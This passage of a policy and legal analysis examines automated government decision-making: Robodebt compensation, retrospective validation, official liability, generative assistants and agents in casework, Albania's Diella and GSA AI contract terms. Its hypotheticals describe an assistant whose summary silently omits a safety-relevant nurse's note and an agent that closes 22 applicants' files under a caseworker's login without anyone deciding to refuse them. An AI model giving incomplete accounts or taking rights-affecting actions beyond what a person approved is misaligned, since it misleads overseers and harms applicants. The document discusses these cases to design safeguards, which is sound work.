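According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the first Robodebt settlement, in 2021, provided $112 million, mostly as interest on the money taken, and the government consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* describes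 this payment as part of the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, it could cost $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who want more must submit evidence, and compensation for a psychiatric illness is capped at $50,000. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

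The jobseeker cases raise the harder question of whether to compensate people whose payments an official would have cancelled anyway after properly considering their circumstances. The employment department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments under a lawful decision. By December 2025, it had paid 604 people about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,445 each.

Case law gives some support for asking what would have happened if officials had acted lawfully. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the government had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy, but awarded only £1 in damages because it could and would have detained them lawfully. The Ombudsman took a different view in the jobseekers' cases. He argued that unlawfully cancelling a payment had immediate consequences, whatever a proper decision might have been, and that it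 was unfair to make people find evidence from three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake.

The Ombudsman's approach seems better for benefits cases. In *Lumba*, the government had case files from which a court could judge what would have happened. Here, nobody had considered the discretion, so the department was guessing how an official might have used it, and it saved money if it guessed that she would have cancelled the payment.

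### Making past decisions lawful

A government can also ask parliament to validate past unlawful decisions. Australia did this for "income apportionment", a different method from Robodebt's. When officials could not tell on which days someone had earned the pay on a payslip, they spread it over two or more benefit fortnights. The law did not allow this before December 2020, but officials had been doing it since at least 1991. The Parliamentary Library (2025) reports in its digest of the bill that the practice could affect debts of $4.4 billion owed by more than 3 million people.

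The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* validates these calculations. Under the bill, a past decision could not be invalid merely because an official had used apportionment, so people could still challenge it on other grounds. The Act also sets up a scheme of one-off payments for each affected debt. The minister said people with debts under $200 would get the full amount back, while those with debts between $200 and $2,000 would get $200.

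The government's main argument was practical. According to the Office of Impact Analysis (2025), the debts were on average 19 years old, people had fully repaid 97 per cent of them, and officials would have had to examine each one by hand. The government also considered the method reasonable, partly because hardly anyone had challenged it for decades. The lack of challenges is weak evidence, since few people on benefits could have known how an official had divided up their pay.

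Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that validation denied people proper consideration of their cases. The government could instead have used a lawful method of recalculation that the Federal Court had endorsed in July 2025, but this would have taken years. The Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did not deal with people whose prosecutions had relied on apportioned income. The government had contacted 159 of them, and in November 2023 two people with affected convictions were serving custodial sentences.

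Validation is easier to defend for a $60 error in a 2004 debt than for a criminal conviction. The bill expressly excluded Robodebt's treatment of income, but the Parliamentary Library found it unclear how this exclusion affected people who had answered a Robodebt letter with payslips. Officials had often apportioned the income on those payslips. People who sent payslips also get nothing from the Robodebt settlement, because their debts were not based on averaging.

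If agencies expect parliament to validate their decisions retrospectively, they have less reason to check a method before using it. A validating Act should therefore at least provide compensation for what people lost because of the error, and parliament should know how large the typical error was before it votes.

### Who bears the cost?

The people affected are harmed first, and the harm continues until the agency acts. The employment department waited about four months to act after receiving draft advice on the jobseeker cancellations. At the average rate of 36 cancellations a month, that delay would have meant more than 100 further cancellations. The Ombudsman thought the department had shifted the risk of being wrong from itself to jobseekers.

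After that, the cost usually falls on the agency, and so on taxpayers. The new Robodebt claim was for misfeasance in public office, which lets people sue over a deliberate or reckless abuse of power. The claimants had to show that an official exceeded her powers while performing public duties, that she knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, that she knew of or was reckless about the likely harm, and that the harm followed. The claim concerned five senior officials, including the head of Human Services and its chief counsel. There was no trial, so the court made no finding against any of them. But Justice Beach thought that if the claimants had proved misfeasance, it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable.

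Officials who approve a system rarely face personal consequences when it fails. Ministers and senior officials can lose their reputations or their jobs, but the failure often comes to light after they have moved on. The Australian Public Service Commission finished its own Robodebt inquiries in September 2024 and found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. It could recommend a fine or demotion only for people who still worked in the public service.

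Suppliers have mostly avoided liability too. People wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan sued companies that had helped to build MiDAS, as well as agency officials, but no court held any of them liable. An agency can protect itself with a contract term that requires the supplier to pay for harm caused by faulty software. Such a term would not help if the supplier built what the agency ordered. Robodebt's averaging worked as its designers intended, and the jobseeker software still followed instructions written before the law changed.

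In a submission to the Attorney-General's Department, the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute proposed that individuals never be held responsible for errors materially caused by an automated system, including errors in how an official used it. Agencies would also have to tell everyone affected. The proposal would give agencies a strong reason to find mistakes early. But it could also prevent them from recovering a large overpayment from someone who knew the money was not hers, so the rule would need an exception for people who acted dishonestly.

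### Is following an approved system an excuse?

Under the home-care department's mandate, caseworkers may use the priority score to decide how soon care begins, but not to refuse it. A caseworker who refuses care because of a low score can't rely on the department's approval, because the approval prohibits this use. If managers set her targets that she could meet only by refusing people with low scores, they share the blame.

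The answer is less obvious when a caseworker follows the mandate exactly and the mandate turns out to be unlawful. One view is that she should be protected because she did not design the tool, she cannot inspect it, and the department's lawyers approved it. If caseworkers had to confirm that each system was lawful, the work would stop, and they might be wrong more often than the lawyers. The opposing view is that an agency's internal approval cannot make an unlawful act lawful, and that unlawful schemes depend on many people each assuming somebody else has checked.

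Courts have given different answers for different kinds of claim. In *Evans* (2000), an English prison governor had calculated a prisoner's release date by the method that earlier court rulings required. Judges later decided that the method was wrong, so the prisoner, Michelle Evans, had been held 59 days too long. The House of Lords held the governor liable for false imprisonment, although the governor was not at fault, and upheld an award of £5,000. Following an approved method is therefore no defence to a claim that does not depend on fault, though in practice the state pays the damages.

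Misfeasance depends on the official's state of mind, so a caseworker who honestly believed that the system was lawful would not be liable for it. Qualified immunity similarly protects American officials unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due-process claims against Michigan agency officials at an early stage because the right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established. The court did not decide whether the officials were at fault.

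No court in these four cases has ruled on how much a junior official may rely on her agency's approval. The 2026 Robodebt judgment came closest, but it approved a settlement and concerned senior people. Justice Beach did think the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the problems had become apparent, than in 2015. This suggests that an official who reasonably trusts a system in its first year may lose that excuse after tribunals have repeatedly rejected the system's results.

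For most caseworkers, following an approved system within its limits should be a reasonable excuse until they learn something that casts real doubt on it. That might be legal advice, a run of lost appeals, or a result that cannot be right, such as a debt for weeks when a person's payslips show no earnings. The caseworker should then report the problem in writing and, if she has the power, stop applying the result to that person. Australian public servants must follow directions only if they are lawful and reasonable, but a caseworker who doubts the system does not necessarily know that a direction to use it is unlawful. She may have to continue with other cases while a lawyer looks into it.

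More senior officials have less excuse because they can get the advice and stop the system. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the employment department should have paused cancellations at the first warning in September 2023, but had no doubt that it should have acted on the draft advice in March 2024. Pausing at the first warning would have been reasonable. If the warning had been wrong, the government would have paid a few hundred people benefits for some extra weeks. The warning was correct, and because the cancellations continued, people already living below the poverty line lost their income for a month.

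A duty to object also achieves little if nobody has to answer the objection. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer on Robodebt, raised her concerns in writing in 2017, including with the head of her department, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The home-care department could amend its mandate to require the approver to answer any written legal objection within 14 days or suspend the disputed use of the score.

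## How do these rules apply to general-purpose assistants and AI agents?

The home-care department's mandate names one tool, one version and a short list of permitted uses. Suppose the department also buys a general-purpose assistant built on a language model. On Monday a caseworker asks it to shorten a letter, on Tuesday to summarise a medical file, and on Wednesday to say which of six applicants sounds most urgent. The software and the licence haven't changed, but she is now using the assistant for a job that the department tested a different tool to do.

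Approval procedures mostly depend on someone being able to describe a system's purpose before staff start using it. With an assistant, a department can approve the product once, for purposes so broad that the approval means little, or try to approve every task its staff think of. An AI agent makes this harder because it works towards a goal through a series of steps, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending messages, often before an official sees any result.

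Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become the system's provider and take on the supplier's duties, including testing and documentation. Once the high-risk rules apply, the caseworker's question on Wednesday could make her whole department the provider. Article 25 makes clear who would be responsible, but it does not help the department find out that she asked the question.

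### What staff may do with generative AI

Governments have tried to fill the gap with policies for staff. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 that they should each write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days, by late December 2025. The memorandum does not list tasks to allow or forbid, so what a caseworker may do depends on her agency's policy. It contains no general ban on using an assistant in decisions about individuals, but the high-impact safeguards apply if the output is a principal basis for the decision.

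Agencies have to keep these policies current as their use of generative AI grows rapidly. At 11 agencies, the number of uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). About 61 per cent were for internal support, such as improving written communications. Officials at four agencies said it was hard to establish policies for the technology because it changed so quickly.

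Other countries give staff more central guidance. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises against letting generative AI make significant decisions alone, such as those about someone's health or safety. It does not rule out officials using an assistant while making such decisions themselves.

Canada's guidance is more cautious. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) tells staff to keep personal information out of public tools and warns that generative AI may not be suitable for administrative decisions. If a department uses it for such decisions, the directive on automated decision-making applies.

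Australia started with stricter rules and later relaxed them. In 2023, interim guidance from its Digital Transformation Agency treated using public AI tools to make decisions as an unacceptable risk. A 2025 security advisory from the Department of Home Affairs made it possible for staff to enter ordinary official information into such tools, but not classified material.

Most of this guidance restricts use based on where the data goes and whether a person makes the final decision. Neither restriction would stop the caseworker on Wednesday if the department runs the assistant on its own secure system, because no data leaves the system and she still signs the decision. A rule based on tasks would work better. The department could let staff use the assistant for any drafting but require separate approval before anyone asks it to score, rank or recommend a result for a named person.

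### How the American inventory counts common tools

The federal inventory of AI uses may give little detail about what staff do with assistants. It grew by about 70 per cent between 2024 and 2025, partly because of wider reporting. But the Office of Management and Budget also introduced a category for widely used commercial tools, so that agencies could concentrate their individual entries on specialised and high-impact uses, according to Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

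Grouping uses into one entry sensibly spares readers 5,000 entries about shortening emails, but the same entry could also cover 40 employees who summarise benefit claims. An agency is supposed to report a high-impact use separately, but it can do so only if it knows what those 40 employees are doing. For example, the Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot products as not high-impact, which remains correct only while staff use them for ordinary office work.

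The definition of an "AI system" in M-25-21 excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor. The safeguards apply to *uses* of AI, so they should still apply when a caseworker ranks applicants with her word processor's assistant. But a busy agency could easily read the definition as an exemption. To check whether staff use assistants this way, the agency could search a sample of prompts for applicants' case numbers.

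### A summary that leaves something out

The summary on Tuesday is the hardest of the caseworker's three requests to classify. Suppose a woman of 79 applies for home care, and her file contains 40 pages of medical reports. On page 31, a district nurse has written that the woman twice left the gas on overnight. The assistant's half-page summary lists her arthritis, blood pressure and medicines, and describes her as "living independently", a phrase from a letter on page 6, but it omits the nurse's note about the gas.

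The caseworker reads the half page, considers whether the woman needs help to live safely at home, and puts her in the slow queue. The caseworker might have arranged care that week if she had read page 31. Every statement in the summary came from the file. The assistant made no recommendation that the caseworker could override, so the problem will not appear in the department's override log.

Australia's High Court considered a similar problem, with a briefing written by people, in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A minister decided to grant land in the Northern Territory for the benefit of its traditional Aboriginal owners. His department's briefing left out a mining company's submissions, which showed that the grant would cost the company far more than an earlier report had assumed. The Court held the decision invalid because the minister had to consider such harm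 using the most recent information available to him. Chief Justice Gibbs, like the British judges in the herbal-substance case, would not accept a summary that omitted a material fact.

The same reasoning should apply to page 31. The statute requires the caseworker to consider the woman's health and living conditions, and the department had the nurse's note all along. But the woman would first have to find out that the caseworker had read only a summary and that the summary was incomplete.

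Other rules might catch the problem earlier:

- **Canada:** The directive covers summaries, so the department would have to assess the assistant for this use before launch.
- **United States:** If the caseworker reads nothing else, the summary is plausibly a principal basis for her decision, and the department must test it.
- **United Kingdom:** A caseworker who reads only the summary may not be taking the relevant data into account, as the regulator's draft guidance expects, but she has still made her own judgement about need, so the answer is uncertain.
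- **European Union:** Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that a summariser is exempt.

Testing would help, but it can't rule out omissions. Suppose nurses mark the material facts in 300 closed files and the assistant's summaries include every one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true share of files with an omission could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, omissions would affect about 300 people a year in a department that receives 30,000 applications.

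Summaries may still be better than unaided reading. A caseworker with ten minutes to read 40 pages will skip some of them, and an assistant could point her to a note she would have missed. The department should therefore compare the assistant with caseworkers under real time pressure, not with an ideal reader. It could also require the caseworker to read the newest medical report and any nurse's notes in full, and use the summary to navigate the rest. Page references help her check what the summary contains, but she would also need a list of the documents the assistant did not draw on to help her look for omissions.

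### Agents that use an official's login

With an agent, the caseworker may not even see a summary. Suppose she tells one to deal with incomplete applications. It finds 60, asks the applicants for the missing documents and waits 14 days. It then closes the files of the 22 applicants who didn't reply, because the staff manual tells caseworkers to do that. It uses her login throughout. Nobody considered whether to refuse those 22 people, but they will not get care unless they apply again.

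The closures may not be decisions under the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, the Australian case about the unread tax letter, because nobody reached a conclusion about the applicants. Under Justice Kerr's approach, they might be decisions that a court could set aside. Either way, the caseworker's power to close a file does not by itself allow an agent to do it for her.

The law is clearer about spending. Under the American E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. A company might therefore have to pay for 500 wheelchairs that its agent ordered by mistake. A federal agency is better protected, because normally only officials with written contracting authority can bind it, and that authority usually has a spending limit. An AI agent working for such an official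 should have a limit no higher than the official's, and preferably much lower.

Few official rules deal specifically with what agents may do. M-25-21 covers fully autonomous systems, but it does not limit what they may spend or send, or specify which steps need a person's approval. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more specific. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require a person's approval. The framework is voluntary and was not written especially for public officials, so it does not cover whether a statute lets an agent act.

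Shared logins create another difficulty, because if an agent opens documents under the caseworker's name, the home-care department's log will list her as having opened reports she never saw. The agent needs its own identity, linked to the person who instructed it. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how to identify software agents and authorise their actions.

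Requiring approval for every step would not work well. If an agent takes 300 steps a day and the caseworker needs two minutes to check each, she would spend ten hours approving them. She would soon start clicking without looking. It is better to keep the checkpoints for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone's rights. The department could add terms like these to its mandate (again, the author's illustration):

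| Agent's action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Only applications assigned to the caseworker who gave the instruction |
| Drafting letters | Allowed, because nothing leaves the department |
| Asking for missing documents | Approved wording only, and no more than 50 messages a day |
| Changing an applicant's record | The caseworker approves each change |
| Spending money | Not allowed |
| Approving, refusing, ranking or closing an application | Not allowed |

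With the daily limit on messages, a mistake would reach 50 people rather than 5,000 before someone noticed, though the limit would not make any single message more accurate.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania appeared to go much further than letting software close files when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government. He said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped issue 36,600 digital documents.

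The legal text did much less, because it gave Rama a task without giving the software any power. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed the decree appointing Rama. Article 2 of the decree added that the prime minister "shall also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The article does not mention tenders. On 15 September, the president approved a cabinet of 16 people that did not include Diella, DW noted.

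Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the provisions about Diella, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a basis in the constitution or legislation. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority. It stated that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

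That principle fits the general rule that software cannot hold a legal power. But the Court did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional, because it found that it could not review them. It found that the provisions affected only the prime minister and were not general rules, that the members of parliament were not a party to a dispute between state bodies, and that Diella was not an office-holder whose appointment it could examine.

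The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it describes Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights that officials use to process data in public procurement. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions. The majority seems right about what Diella is, but its reasoning awkwardly allows a government to call software a minister and avoid the checks on ministers because the software is not one.

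The government has considerably scaled back its promise about tenders. It now says that technology will support every stage while people make the decisions. In November 2026 Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He also reported that the share of contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, but the new system cannot have caused that fall because it has not been built yet.

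The plans would still give Diella a great deal of influence. Rama expects it to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the methods for evaluating bids. If a specification requires a machine that only one company makes, that company will win no matter who signs the contract. Albania will need an ordinary mandate for each of these tasks, with a named approver and tested limits. It will also need to monitor the people who configure the software. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by a network of investigative journalists, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, but it shows why replacing the person who signs would not be enough to prevent corruption.

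### When the supplier sets the limits

A supplier's terms may forbid an official from using an assistant for a task even when she has statutory authority and her department's approval. The Canadian guide on generative AI noted that some suppliers prohibited using their products for high-impact decisions. Such a term does not take away a caseworker's legal power to decide, but if she uses the product anyway, her department breaches its contract and could lose access.

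The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, introduced a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, assistants and agents that process government data. The clause generally takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, including terms that an employee accepts with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

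The clause also lets the government run its own tests and suspend use of a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance problems. Suppliers must report within seven days any change that makes a model materially more biased, less accurate or less well guarded.

This notice is useful to a department whose mandate covers only the version it tested, but the supplier judges whether a change is material. The supplier might not have to report a change that alters which facts appear in a summary but leaves average accuracy the same. A department that decides 500 applications a week could decide all 500 with a worse model before it received notice. It should therefore negotiate for a fixed version, or at least rerun its own test files every week.

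The government has good reasons to want control. Officials answer to courts and legislatures for how they use their powers, while a supplier answers mainly to its owners. An agency also cannot plan its work around terms that a company may rewrite at short notice.

Suppliers reply that the government is asking for too much. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, considered some of the obligations in the summer's draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Suppliers often know better than their customers where a model is unreliable, so a supplier's ban on some uses may be a safety warning as much as a commercial condition.

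Some outside experts worry about the reverse, that the government could put pressure on suppliers. The clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts. An official who could force a supplier to change a model's outputs might influence the summaries that thousands of caseworkers read.

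A disagreement between an AI company and the government over how a model may be used can end up in court, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

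According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. One argument for the government is that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The company's side can argue that a supplier may choose what it sells and for which purposes, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

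Meanwhile, civilian agencies have continued to buy from Anthropic. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with the company and offered agencies a 40 per cent discount on usage, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

A supplier's terms are a poor way to limit an official's power, whichever side is right about the military. Applicants usually have no say in those terms, and the next contract may not include them. If the home-care department wants to keep its assistant from ranking applicants, it should ban the practice in its own staff policy and have the software block such requests.
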